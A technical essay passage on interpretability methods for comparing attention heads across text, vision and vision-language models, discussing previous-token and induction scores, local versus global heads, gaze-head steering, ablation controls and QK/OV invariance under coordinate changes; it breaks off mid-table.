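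The label "native" doesn't reliably indicate that a model learned from text and images together from the start. The InternVL3 paper calls its method native multimodal pretraining because the model learns from both in a single stage. But that stage starts from the weights of an already trained language model, which for InternVL3-8B is Qwen2.5. The 15 shared addresses show that this kind of joint training leaves much of what the model inherited intact.

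Evidence on models like Chameleon is scarcer, and none of the four studies of inheritance and shared backbones discussed above included one. Gemma 3 comes closest, since Google mixed images into its pretraining. Li and colleagues found heads in it that retrieve from text and heads that retrieve from images, but both versions they compared had already learned from images, so their results can't show whether the text role came first.

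A useful experiment would measure how much the top text and image heads overlap in a model trained on both from scratch. If about half were shared there too, training on text first would not be necessary to explain shared heads. If few were shared, the overlap in Qwen3-VL-8B would look more like a result of adding images to a language model that already had retrieval heads.

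## When do similar attention patterns show that two heads are the same type?

If two models don't derive from the same earlier model, a head's layer and index don't help identify its counterpart, so researchers have to compare what the heads do. They usually start with attention patterns, because a model computes them on every run. A large model produces a thousand or more for each input, too many to compare by eye, so researchers reduce each pattern to a few scores and use those to name the heads.

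### From a pattern to a label

The previous-token score is the average attention that each position pays to the one before it. For an input of T tokens:

$$\text{PT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

A head that always attends one place back scores 1.

The induction score needs an input with a known repeat. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a series of N = 1,000 common tokens followed by the same series again, and computes

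$$\text{IND} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} A_{N+j,\;j+1}$$

The token at position N + j first appeared at position j, so the token that followed it is at position j + 1. If the series is A B C D E, the second B is at position 7, and the score counts its attention to position 3, where the first C is.

Studies use different inputs. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) averages over 128 sequences, each with 100 random tokens that occur twice. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) use 50 passages of 64 tokens from simple stories, which contain only naturally occurring repeats.

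Researchers need a threshold to turn a score into a label. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sets it at 0.20 for previous-token heads and 0.15 for induction heads. S, Sojitra and Chauhan list five induction heads that score between 0.19 and 0.25, while their top three previous-token heads score about 0.95 to 0.97. So a head can be labelled an induction head even if it fits its ideal pattern much less closely than a previous-token head fits its own. There may be no natural threshold either. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, previous-token and induction scores both decline gradually from the top head down.

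*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) instead compares a head's attention with what an evenly spread pattern would give:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here k is the number of target positions. A head gets a label if its highest selectivity is at least 30. With one target in 64 tokens, a head needs an attention weight of about 0.48, and none of the five induction heads in *Through the Bottleneck* would qualify. In a text of 2,000 tokens, a weight of 0.015 would be enough.

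Scores with the same name can also measure different things. The "induction score" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* calls that the duplicate-token pattern and, like Olsson and colleagues, reserves "induction" for attention to the token after the copy. A perfect induction head in this second sense would get about zero on the *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* score. So even between two language models, matching labels are informative only if the formulas and inputs also match, because those choices change which heads a study selects.

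### The same score on a grid of patches

Take an image of 14 by 14 patches, numbered row by row from 1 to 196. Patch 30 is the second patch in the third row. Patch 29 is its left neighbour, and the patch directly above it is number 16, which is 14 positions back. Patch 29 is the first in its row, so its "previous token" is patch 28, at the far right of the row above. The same happens at the start of 13 rows. (Patch 1 has no patch before it.)

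The score therefore depends heavily on the direction in which a head looks. Suppose four heads each give all their attention to one neighbour, and attend to the class token where that neighbour doesn't exist:

| The head always attends to | Distance in the sequence | Previous-token score | Possible under a causal mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the left neighbour | 1 back | 0.93 | yes |
| the patch above | 14 back | 0 | yes |
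| the right neighbour | 1 ahead | 0 | no |
| the patch below | 14 ahead | 0 | no |

All four follow equally simple rules, and rotating the image by a quarter turn would turn "left" into "above". But the usual score picks out only the first, which scores 182/195 rather than 1 because the 13 patches that start later rows have no left neighbour. A better score for images would average the attention at each two-dimensional offset, using only patches that have a neighbour there.

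This fixes the arithmetic, but researchers still have to decide which offset counts as "previous". A token in a text has one immediate predecessor, while an image patch away from the border has eight adjacent patches. Trained models can also treat the vertical and horizontal directions separately. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied ViTs with rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on the patch's row or column. They switched the rotations off in the first six of twelve layers and on again in the last six, so that the later layers had to reconstruct where each patch was. In one model, also keeping the rotations off in head 6 of each later layer lowered a classifier's accuracy at recovering a patch's row by 5.2 percentage points, but its accuracy for the column by only 0.1. Head numbers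 are arbitrary, so these are six separate heads, any of which may be responsible. Still, most of the heads that mattered most for this recovery favoured one direction over the other, and a single score for "the previous patch" would miss that difference.

Even when the offset is right, a vision head's score isn't directly comparable to a text head's, because the vision head has no causal mask. A text head at position 2 can attend to only two tokens, so if it spreads its attention evenly, the previous token gets half. Over 196 tokens, even attention gives a previous-token score of about 0.025 with a causal mask and 0.005 without one, so the text head would look almost five times as selective although neither head favors any token. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulated random attention in short contexts and found that a weight had to reach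 0.72 with 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16 to exceed chance at the 1% level. A threshold of 0.15 would therefore be too low for a 16-token text, but on a grid of 196 patches it is about 29 times the weight each patch would get from even attention.

Scores that add up attention over many tokens have the opposite problem. If a VLM receives 196 image tokens and 20 text tokens, a head that attends evenly to all of them puts 91% of its attention on the image. Doubling the resolution in each direction gives 784 image tokens and raises the figure to 98%. Such a head could easily be mistaken for an image specialist. Dividing a head's score by the share that even attention would produce corrects for the number of tokens, but not for a few image tokens that act as attention sinks, drawing attention regardless of their content.

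### Local and global heads

Researchers who study ViTs have mostly used a measure that suits a grid better. Mean attention distance weights the distance d between two patches by the attention between them, and averages over all N patches:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\, d(i,j)$$

Heads with a low attention distance are called local, and those with a high one global. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the measure for ViTs as a counterpart to the receptive field of a convolutional network, the area of the image that affects one of its units. They found both kinds of head in the lowest layers, and longer distances in deeper ones. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) averaged the distance over 5,000 images and found both kinds in the two lowest layers of a large ViT, but only global heads in the two highest.

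The class token needs care here because it has no place on the grid. Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, published code that drops the class token without rescaling the remaining weights. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the class token and spreads the rest evenly over 196 patches of 16 pixels. The code gives a mean distance of about 12 pixels, less than the width of one patch, so the head looks extremely local. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one raises the distance to about 116 pixels, which makes the same head look global.

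Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, do rescale distance, expressing it as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. They trained a small ViT on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, with eight different training recipes. Four included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The most local head had a mean distance of 0.024 or less in those four recipes and 0.210 or more in the others. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Adding only CutMix to the basic recipe raised accuracy from 48.5% to 55.1%, while adding only AutoAugment, which alters the colours and geometry of training images, raised it to 55.2% without producing such a local head.

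These very local heads are poor counterparts of the previous-token head, however, because they attend mostly to their own position. On the 8 by 8 grid used here, adjacent patches are 0.10 apart, so a head that always attended to its left neighbour would have a distance of about 0.10. A head at 0.024 must place at least three quarters of its attention on its own patch, and the most extreme head, at 0.008, must place more than nine tenths there.

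The effect was also much weaker on other images. With CutMix in the recipe, the lowest distance was 0.199 on CIFAR-10 and 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.317 and 0.301 for the basic recipe. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained only one model per recipe, with 2.4 million parameters. These results suggest to me that a ViT may lack a type of head because of its training recipe rather than anything about vision in general. Locality can also come from a model's design. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* adds a learnable preference for neighbouring patches to the attention scores to help with segmentation (assigning each pixel to an object).

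The closest visual match to a previous-token head is the offset local head, which attends to a neighbour in a fixed direction. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found these heads consistently in ViTs trained with different kinds of supervision. They might serve to compute convolutions. A convolutional layer computes its output at each pixel by multiplying each nearby pixel by its own matrix and adding up the results. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that attention can do the same if each head attends to one fixed offset. Nine heads can then reproduce any 3 by 3 convolution, provided each head has enough dimensions. In their small trained models, the heads in the early layers attended to positions that formed a grid around the current pixel.

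In this construction, the QK circuits determine only the offsets. The OV circuits alone determine what the layer computes with them, for instance whether it blurs the image or detects edges. Two layers could therefore have the same nine attention patterns and compute different things. Likewise, a previous-token head in a text model may have the same pattern as an offset head in a ViT, while the text head supplies information to an induction head and the ViT head contributes to a filter.

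Heads with similar attention patterns can produce them in different ways. *Chimera* (2026) examined local heads in two generators with rotary encoding, Wan2.2 for video and FLUX.2 for images. In one part of Wan2.2, selected local heads put 0.967 of their attention on nearby tokens. That share was still 0.944 when only the fastest-rotating third of the query and key channels was kept. These channels are the most sensitive to small differences in position. In FLUX.2, keeping only the fast channels reduced the share from 0.926 to 0.190, because local heads there also need unrotated channels, which select tokens by content. The label "local" therefore covers both heads that depend almost entirely on position and heads that combine position with content.

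Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, tested how well position alone explains what heads do in V-JEPA, a video transformer with 384 heads. Disabling the quarter of heads with the most spatially local attention lowered action-recognition accuracy by 43.6 percentage points. The researchers then replaced each of these heads' attention patterns with a fixed one, calculated by averaging the head's usual attention at every relative offset in space and time. The heads still passed on information from the current video, but its content no longer affected where they attended. This recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, so a purely positional description accounts for just over half of what these heads contribute to the task, at least when all of them are replaced together.

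A local head can also have distant effects. Yang and colleagues slightly disturbed the central patch of a video and measured the response at the border of the same 14 by 14 frame. In early layers, the response was stronger when they kept only the more global half of the heads, but in deeper layers it was stronger with only the more local half, because many short steps had carried the disturbance outwards.

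The label also doesn't predict which heads matter most in another kind of model. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) sorted heads by how far away they attend in language models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Removing the most global quarter in each layer reduced accuracy much more than removing the most local quarter, and the gap grew when the evidence was further from the mask. The contrast with V-JEPA may come from the difference in tasks as much as the difference between text and video, since a question with distant evidence needs long-range attention.

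### One head, several behaviours

All these scores depend on the inputs that researchers choose. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used a visualisation tool of the same name to examine heads in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 over a broad sample of text. Earlier work had identified one of these heads, which attends from each line break to the previous one, as part of how the model tracks line width. On the broader sample, Luger and colleagues found that this head also connects the parts of years and long words that the model's tokenizer splits up. For instance, it attends from "776" back to "1" in 1776, and from "ability" back to "interpret".

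Luger and colleagues were fairly confident that the head's three behaviours are unrelated, because its queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each one. They note that a more direct test would be to split the head into three and check that the parts together reproduce the original.

Two of the three behaviours connect adjacent tokens, so this head would get a substantial previous-token score on a history text full of dates and long words. On text with a fixed line width, it would look like a line-break head. More examples of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because text without years can't reveal how the head treats them. The inputs can also hide the limits of a behaviour. Luger and colleagues found that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986, but not for later years, only after they varied the year in a fixed sentence.

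A narrow test may also capture only one case of a more general behaviour. Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in the broad sample were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head helps the model repeat relevant content from earlier in any kind of text.

Induction scores have a similar limitation. One head in the same model attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", then copies the line break. It works like an ordinary induction head except that it matches by sound, so a score that requires an exact repeat does not count this example. Such looser matching is more common in the later layers.

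Attention patterns can also mislead about what information a head reads. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a different head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The same can happen in a ViT, where a patch in a deeper layer carries information from elsewhere in the image. A heat map over the original picture shows which position the head reads from, but not what information is stored there.

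### What patterns are good for

Attention patterns are still a sensible place to start. Scoring them requires no interventions or further training, so Nanda could map every head in about 40 models. They are also easier to compare across models than weights, which depend on each model's own coordinates. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the token after an earlier copy of the current token, that means the same thing in any language model tested on the same sequence.

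The scores are most useful for choosing which heads to investigate. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) studies speech recognisers that feed converted audio into a language model. It ranks the language model's heads by their induction scores on random text tokens. To test whether the top heads also matter for speech, it stops them from attending to the speech and compares the rise in transcription errors with the rise when random heads in the same layers are blocked instead.

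A match is stronger evidence when the researcher controls the relation that the heads are supposed to follow. With random tokens, the researcher can move the earlier copy and check that the attention moves with it. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring patches often look alike, so a head that attends to similar content may produce nearly the same map as a head that always attends to the adjacent patch. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the patches of an image while leaving the position signals in place, to measure what a model represents about position alone. The same shuffling could distinguish the two heads, because the position-based head would keep attending to the adjacent position while the content-based head would follow the similar patches to their new places.

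If two heads passed such tests on a wide range of inputs, and scored clearly above the level expected by chance in their own models, it would be justified to call both "offset heads", since that name only describes where a head attends. To call both "induction heads", we would also need to show that each copies what it attends to, which we can't tell from an attention pattern.

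## What does disabling a head add to the comparison?

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but the model may barely use what the head reads. To test whether it does, researchers change the head while the model runs and measure the effect on the answer. They can do this in several ways, and each removes something different.

### What each intervention removes

Zeroing a head's output removes everything the head writes, including any part that stays nearly constant across inputs. Later layers have learned to work with that part present, so removing it can disrupt the model even if the head contributes nothing specific to the task. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs keeps the constant part and removes what depends on the current input. Activation patching instead replaces the output of the head, or of another part of the model, with what it produced on a different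 input. If the answer changes as expected for that input, the researcher also learns what information the patched part carried.

These methods can disagree about which heads matter. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, broke 1,409 visual questions into 5,744 subquestions and labelled each with one of eight functions, such as recalling a fact or doing arithmetic. They call the dataset CogVision. For each function, they trained a classifier on every head's output to recognise the subquestions that use it, and selected the 10% of heads with the most accurate classifiers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they then disabled these heads in three ways:

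| Replacement for the heads' output | Accuracy left, language knowledge recall | Accuracy left, math reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| almost zero (the output times a small factor) | 57.1% | 2.4% |
| average output on another function | 10.0% | 37.2% |
| output on a random subquestion from another function | 12.9% | 17.1% |

With near-zeroing, the model seems to depend far more on its math heads than on its recall heads. With averages, the order is reversed.

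Other interventions change where a head attends. Subtracting a large number from certain tokens' scores before the softmax makes their weights zero, which blocks the head's attention to them. The head can still attend to the other tokens, but their weights grow because all the weights must add up to one. If a head puts 30% of its attention on an image and 70% on text, blocking the image multiplies every text weight by about 1.4.

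Steering pushes a head's attention towards a chosen region. If I is the set of image tokens, R the tokens of the target region and z the scores before the softmax, the intervention is

$$\tilde z_{ij} = z_{ij} + \beta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j \in R] - \mathbb{1}[j \in I \setminus R]\big)$$

Steering adds β to the scores of target tokens, subtracts β from those of other image tokens, and leaves the scores of text tokens unchanged, but the text's share of the attention still changes. Suppose a head puts 5% of its attention on the target region, 10% on the rest of the image and 85% on text. With β = 3, the target's share rises to about 54% and the text's falls to 46%. With β = 10, the target gets 99.9%. Strong steering therefore also cuts the head off from the text and overrides its QK circuit almost completely, leaving its OV circuit to act on tokens that the researcher has chosen.

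Blocking a head tests whether the model needs it for a task, while steering tests whether changing where the head attends can change the answer. A head may be steerable but unnecessary if the model normally gets the same information by another route. Steering a necessary head may have little effect on the answer if other heads that carry the original information outweigh the change.

### Steering with gaze heads

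The best-known steering result for a VLM comes from Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*. They looked for heads in Qwen3-VL-8B whose attention follows the part of an image that the model is describing. They gave it 500 comic strips of six panels each and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is

$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

Here A_{k,k} is the attention from the last token of the prompt to panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over the strips. The 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, are mostly in layers 20 to 28.

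They then steered these heads towards one panel of a new strip while asking about its main action. A language model judged which panel the answer described best. Over 3,000 trials, the answer matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Steering 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%. Steering every head gave 0.9%, mostly because the output became incoherent. This may have happened because no head could still attend to the prompt.

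Steering the heads also worked during generation. When Gandikota and Bau moved the target every 50 tokens, the model finished describing one panel and then described the new one. On photographs, steering these heads towards an object made the model name it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

This is good evidence that the gaze heads can move the answer, but weaker evidence that they form a distinct type. The random control's success rate depends heavily on which heads are eligible, and it rose from 14.6% to 38.6% when Gandikota and Bau drew the heads from those below the median gaze score. They also steered two sets of 100 heads selected by earlier methods, one for paying unusually high attention to the image and the other for concentrating that attention on a small area. Steering these sets succeeded 69.0% and 60.2% of the time, although any two of the three sets, including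 the gaze heads, shared only 26 to 43 heads.

### Twelve ways to select visual heads

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined how much such findings depend on the score that selects the heads. Their version of the gaze score gave exactly the same top 100 as an independent implementation. They then varied three parts of the procedure on Qwen3-VL-8B:

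- The question named either a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or an object ("Find the truck.").
- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question, or from the answer as the model generated it.
- The strips showed either comic panels or photographs.

The combinations give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings, including the one for gaze heads and those for the visual retrieval heads of Park, Choi and colleagues. Each setting produces its own top 100 heads. Two random halves of the same data gave sets that shared 96 to 99 heads. The sets shared a median of 84 heads when the pictures changed, 55 when the question type changed, and 49 when attention was measured from a different place. All of these overlaps are far above the 9 or so heads expected by chance, but about half of a set can depend on a detail of the scoring.

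To test necessity, Kadir and Sonntag blocked each set's attention to all image tokens while the model answered multiple-choice questions about the object in a photograph. The necessity score is the fall in the probability of the correct answer, minus the fall when the photograph doesn't show the object in question. For steerability, they arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and steered the heads either to the cell with the correct answer, c, or to the cell of a wrong answer, d:

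$$\text{steering score} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid \text{steer to } c) - P(c \mid \text{steer to } d)\big]$$

A score of 1 would mean that steering completely controls the answer, and a negative score that it pushes the model away from the chosen cell. Kadir and Sonntag compared each set with 20 sets of layer-matched random heads, whose average steering scores are in brackets:

| Question names | Attention measured from | Necessity, comics | Necessity, photos | Steering, comics | Steering, photos |
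|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a position | last prompt token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 (−0.039) | 0.159 (0.092) |
| a position | question words | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 (0.061) | 0.169 (−0.056) |
| a position | answer tokens | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 (−0.079) | 0.073 (0.025) |
| an object | last prompt token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 (0.303) | −0.132 (0.257) |
| an object | question words | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.148 (0.147) |
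| an object | answer tokens | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 (0.173) | 0.102 (0.084) |

The necessity scores depend mainly on where attention is measured from. All four sets based on the question words beat all 20 of their random sets. None of the four sets based on the last prompt token, which include both versions of the gaze-head setting, beat all 20 of theirs.

With only 20 random sets, no setting can pass a correction for twelve tests, because even a head set that beats all 20 gets a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for the two highest-scoring settings, but not for the other ten, which could not pass. In both of the top settings, the head set beat all 250, by 17 to 19 standard deviations, and passed the correction.

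"Necessary" is a strong word for these effects. Blocking the highest-scoring set from the image lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to 0.883, so the model could still usually identify the object. The loss was greater in a harder test, which hid either the target cell of a grid or another cell from the heads. In that test, blocking the two highest-scoring sets had 47% and 53% of the effect of greying out the cell, while blocking the last-token sets had at most 1%.

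No set steered significantly better than its layer-matched random sets. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a single random set, as in the gaze-head experiment, is a very unreliable control. This spread also means a discovered set would need a large advantage to reach significance. The object-question set from comics scored 0.173 while its 20 random sets averaged −0.086, but the difference was not significant because two of the random sets scored at least as high.

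### Why the steering results disagree

Gaze heads redirected 83.1% of answers in one study, but their comic-strip setting had a steering score of about zero in the other. Both studies used the same model, selection score and strength (β = 10,000), so none of these explains the difference on its own.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Gandikota and Bau showed that their heads steer, while Kadir and Sonntag asked whether they steer better than comparable heads. Gandikota and Bau drew their random heads evenly from layers 20 to 35, so only about half were in the layers where gaze heads are concentrated. A layer-matched set would have been a stricter control, and using many such sets would have been stricter still.

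This doesn't explain why the score itself was near zero, but the difference between the tasks may. Gandikota and Bau let the model describe a panel freely, while Kadir and Sonntag had it choose a letter. To choose the right letter, the model has to connect the contents of a cell with one of the options in the text. If some of the steered heads help with that step, strong steering would disrupt it by cutting those heads off from the text.

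A pilot experiment by Kadir and Sonntag fits this explanation fairly well. With β = 3, which leaves many heads with substantial attention on text, the gaze-head setting from comics scored 0.308, and its five random sets averaged −0.134. The object-question set based on question words scored 0.869 on comics but fell to 0.317 at β = 10. The gaze-head setting from photographs doesn't fit, because it scored only 0.027 at β = 3. Gandikota and Bau tried strengths of 1, 10 and several higher values, so they would have missed a peak at 3.

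Weak steering is also a flawed test because the discovered heads could steer better simply because the same steering strength moves their attention further. They put roughly 19% of their attention on images, compared with about 5% for the random heads. If that attention is spread evenly over four cells, β = 3 raises the target cell's share to about 54% for a discovered head and only 21% for a random one. A fair comparison would match random heads on image attention as well as layer, and would use both free descriptions and letters on the same pictures over a range of strengths.

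### The same loss from different steps

Previous-token and induction heads perform different steps, yet removing either can cause the same loss. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) analyzed a similar chain of steps in Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model strips of panels, with a shape and a letter in each panel, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

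They patched parts of a run on one strip into a run on another, choosing pairs so that each kind of transferred information led to a different letter. They found three steps. At the word "star", 16 *binding heads* in layers 15 to 21 match the word to a panel. Another 16 *relay heads*, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the panel's location to the colon after "Answer", where the model must produce the letter. There, 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 use the location to read the letter from the image.

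When Gandikota and colleagues patched in the binding heads' outputs from another run, the model answered with the letter at that run's location in 85.9% of cases. It did the same in 87.5% of cases when they patched what the relay heads read, and in 74.0% when they patched the gaze heads' queries. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect in the binding and gaze tests.

The published gaze heads seem to belong mainly to the reading step. The earlier top 100 includes 23 of the 32 new gaze heads, when chance would predict about three. Patching the queries of the whole top 100 redirected the answer in 64.2% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the smaller set. Binding and relay depend on sets that the researchers found separately. Some of the other 77 published heads may still take part in those steps, especially as the relay heads' layers overlap with theirs. But the separate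 sets do mean that we can't tell from successful steering of a description whether a head finds the panel, carries its location or reads it.

When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the relay heads from attending to the text, 7.8% of answers survived. When they blocked both routes for reading the letter from the image, 2.6% survived. From these two numbers alone, a researcher might conclude that the two interventions had disabled the same kind of head.

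*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) reports a similar dependence between tasks in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5. The heads that matter most for naming an object are largely different from those that matter most for giving the coordinates of a box around it. But localization also depends on the heads that are critical for naming, apparently because the model identifies the object before it locates it. A researcher who disables a naming head and checks only the boxes can therefore mistake it for a localization head.

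### When other heads compensate

Blocking can also make an active head look useless. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked only the gaze heads at the colon from attending to the image, 88.2% of answers survived. The letter was still available because it had also passed from the image into the tokens between "star" and the colon. When the researchers blocked that path too, the figure fell to 2.6%.

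This may explain why the heads were not measurably necessary in the gaze-head settings of the twelve-setting experiment. There, Kadir and Sonntag found that blocking the highest-scoring set only at the question and answer options had the full effect, while blocking it only at the last token had none. Heads selected for what they read at the last token may well be reading information the model has already collected elsewhere. Heads selected from the question words may include some that collect or bind that information, although nobody seems to have compared the two sets directly.

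Redundancy within a set of heads can also hide what each head contributes. Two settings based on question words shared 79 heads, which together had a clear effect on necessity. But when Kadir and Sonntag drew random subsets of 21 from these heads, the subsets had no detectable effect on average. Researchers who tested only a few heads at a time might have concluded that none of the 79 mattered.

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest small example in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to answer questions about ordered pairs of images. The context gave the order of every neighbouring pair, and the model had to find the queried pair there and copy its label. The second layer developed induction heads for this. The researchers measured each head's induction strength as its attention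 to the correct label minus its average attention to the incorrect ones.

Geerts and colleagues removed the second-layer heads one at a time. Removing head 4, which had low induction strength, did the most damage, while removing any of the others had little effect. But when the researchers kept only head 4 and one other head, accuracy rose with the other head's induction strength. The induction heads could apparently replace one another, so removing only one at a time hid their importance, while head 4 had no substitute. The researchers suggest that head 4 routes information that the rest of the circuit needs, though these ablations don't show what that information is.

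Disabling a single head measures only what that head adds while every other head is still available. Two heads in different models can therefore play the same role even if disabling them reduces performance by different amounts. For example, a head in a vision-language model might have a substitute while its counterpart in a smaller language model has none. Disabling progressively larger groups of heads helps to detect such substitutes, as does disabling all but one head in a group.

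### Matching a text task with an image task

Comparing losses across modalities also requires tasks on which a given loss means the same thing. Suppose that disabling a head costs a language model 30 points on a text question and that disabling another costs a VLM 15 points on an image question. The first head seems twice as important. But if the models score 95% and 60% with all heads working, and both score 25% when the evidence is missing, both heads account for 43% of what the evidence contributes. A comparable measure is

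$$\text{share lost} = \frac{P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{head disabled}}}{P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{evidence removed}}}$$

The denominator has to be measured for each task, because even two tasks on the same pictures can depend on the same tokens to different degrees. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object with an average image token, InternVL-3.5's localization accuracy fell from 72.6% to 11.3% and its naming accuracy fell from 83.3% to 33.2%.

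Sometimes a model doesn't need the evidence to answer the question. On one set of 40 questions converted from the MathVista benchmark, Kadir and Sonntag found that Qwen3-VL-8B answered 82.5% correctly with the real image and 85% with a blank grey one. Blocking a head from the image could hardly reduce accuracy there, even if the head were vital for reading pictures. A text question can have the same flaw if the model can answer it without the passage.

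The best comparison therefore uses two tasks with the same question and answer choices, where the model can get the answer only from the supplied evidence, which is text in one task and an image in the other. The intervention should also be the same in both tasks. If an experiment stops one head from attending to the image but zeroes another head's entire output, the first head loses only one source of information, while the second loses its whole effect on the model.

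### Specific loss or general damage

Disabling enough heads will make a model fail at almost any task, so a fall in accuracy on one task could mean either that the disabled heads have a specific role in it or that the model is damaged more generally. Comparing the result with the effect of disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers controls for part of this, since disabling heads in some layers may disrupt the model more than in others.

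Kadir and Sonntag also ran more demanding controls, applying the same block on image attention to attention-sink heads, heads that attend mostly to text, three entire layers, and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. These controls had necessity scores from −0.001 to 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the discovered set of 100 heads. Blocking text attention in most of the control sets substantially reduced accuracy on text questions, so disabling them could do damage. The 100 heads with the most image attention scored −0.002, which also rules out the explanation that any heads that attend heavily to the image are necessary.

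Another safeguard is to test a second ability. Jiang and colleagues disabled the heads for one CogVision function and measured accuracy on another. They report significantly larger losses when the heads and the task belonged to the same function, which general damage alone wouldn't produce. This tests a head's label better than comparing the head only with random heads.

The separation is far from complete, however. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the selected heads belonged to more than one function. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Jiang and colleagues disabled the heads for recalling language knowledge, and the model then correctly answered only 16.7% of the math subquestions it had previously got right. They interpret this as a hierarchy in which recall supports later reasoning. That is plausible, but the input to each later subquestion included the model's own earlier answers, so a wrong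 fact could have led to a wrong math answer even if the arithmetic still worked.

The accuracy lost when heads are disabled also varies greatly between models. Jiang and colleagues selected heads in six VLMs for high-level visual reception, which covers recognising objects and scenes. They then disabled those heads and tested the models on OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Accuracy fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the other five models, it changed by three points or less, and in two of them it rose slightly. The paper describes a significant drop across all models, but its figures don't support that. The selection procedure and label were the same for all six models, but only one clearly depended on the selected heads for this task.

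## What would it mean for two heads to share QK and OV structure?

A head's weights and inputs determine its attention patterns and outputs, so the most direct way to compare two heads would be to compare their QK and OV matrices. But comparing these matrices number by number doesn't work, even for two language models of the same size and design.

The coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Two training runs therefore have no reason to arrive at the same orientation, and the direction that marks a word as plural in one model may carry something unrelated in the other.

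To see what this does to a head, replace every vector x in the stream by Bx, where B is an invertible matrix. Each matrix that reads from the stream must now undo the change first, so $W_V$ becomes $W_V B^{-1}$, and likewise for $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The matrix that writes, $W_O$, becomes $B W_O$. The two circuits turn into

$$W_{OV}' = B\,W_{OV}\,B^{-1}, \qquad W_{QK}' = (B^{-1})^{T}\,W_{QK}\,B^{-1}$$

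The head does the same thing as before, although every entry in its matrices may be different. Multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by that matrix's inverse leaves the OV circuit unchanged, so it makes sense to compare the QK and OV products but not the four separate matrices.

### What survives a change of coordinates

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. If v is an eigenvector of the OV matrix, then in the new coordinates

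$$W_{OV}'\,(Bv) = B\,W_{OV}\,v = \lambda\,(Bv)$$

The eigenvector has moved, but its eigenvalue is the same. The eigenvalues of the OV matrix therefore survive any invertible change.

Singular values are less robust. They measure how much a matrix lengthens vectors along its main input directions, and lengths change when B stretches the space. If B is a rotation, its inverse equals its transpose, and both circuits become $B\,W\,B^{T}$. Their singular values then stay the same. A two-dimensional OV matrix shows the difference:

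| Change of coordinates | OV matrix, row by row | Eigenvalues | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
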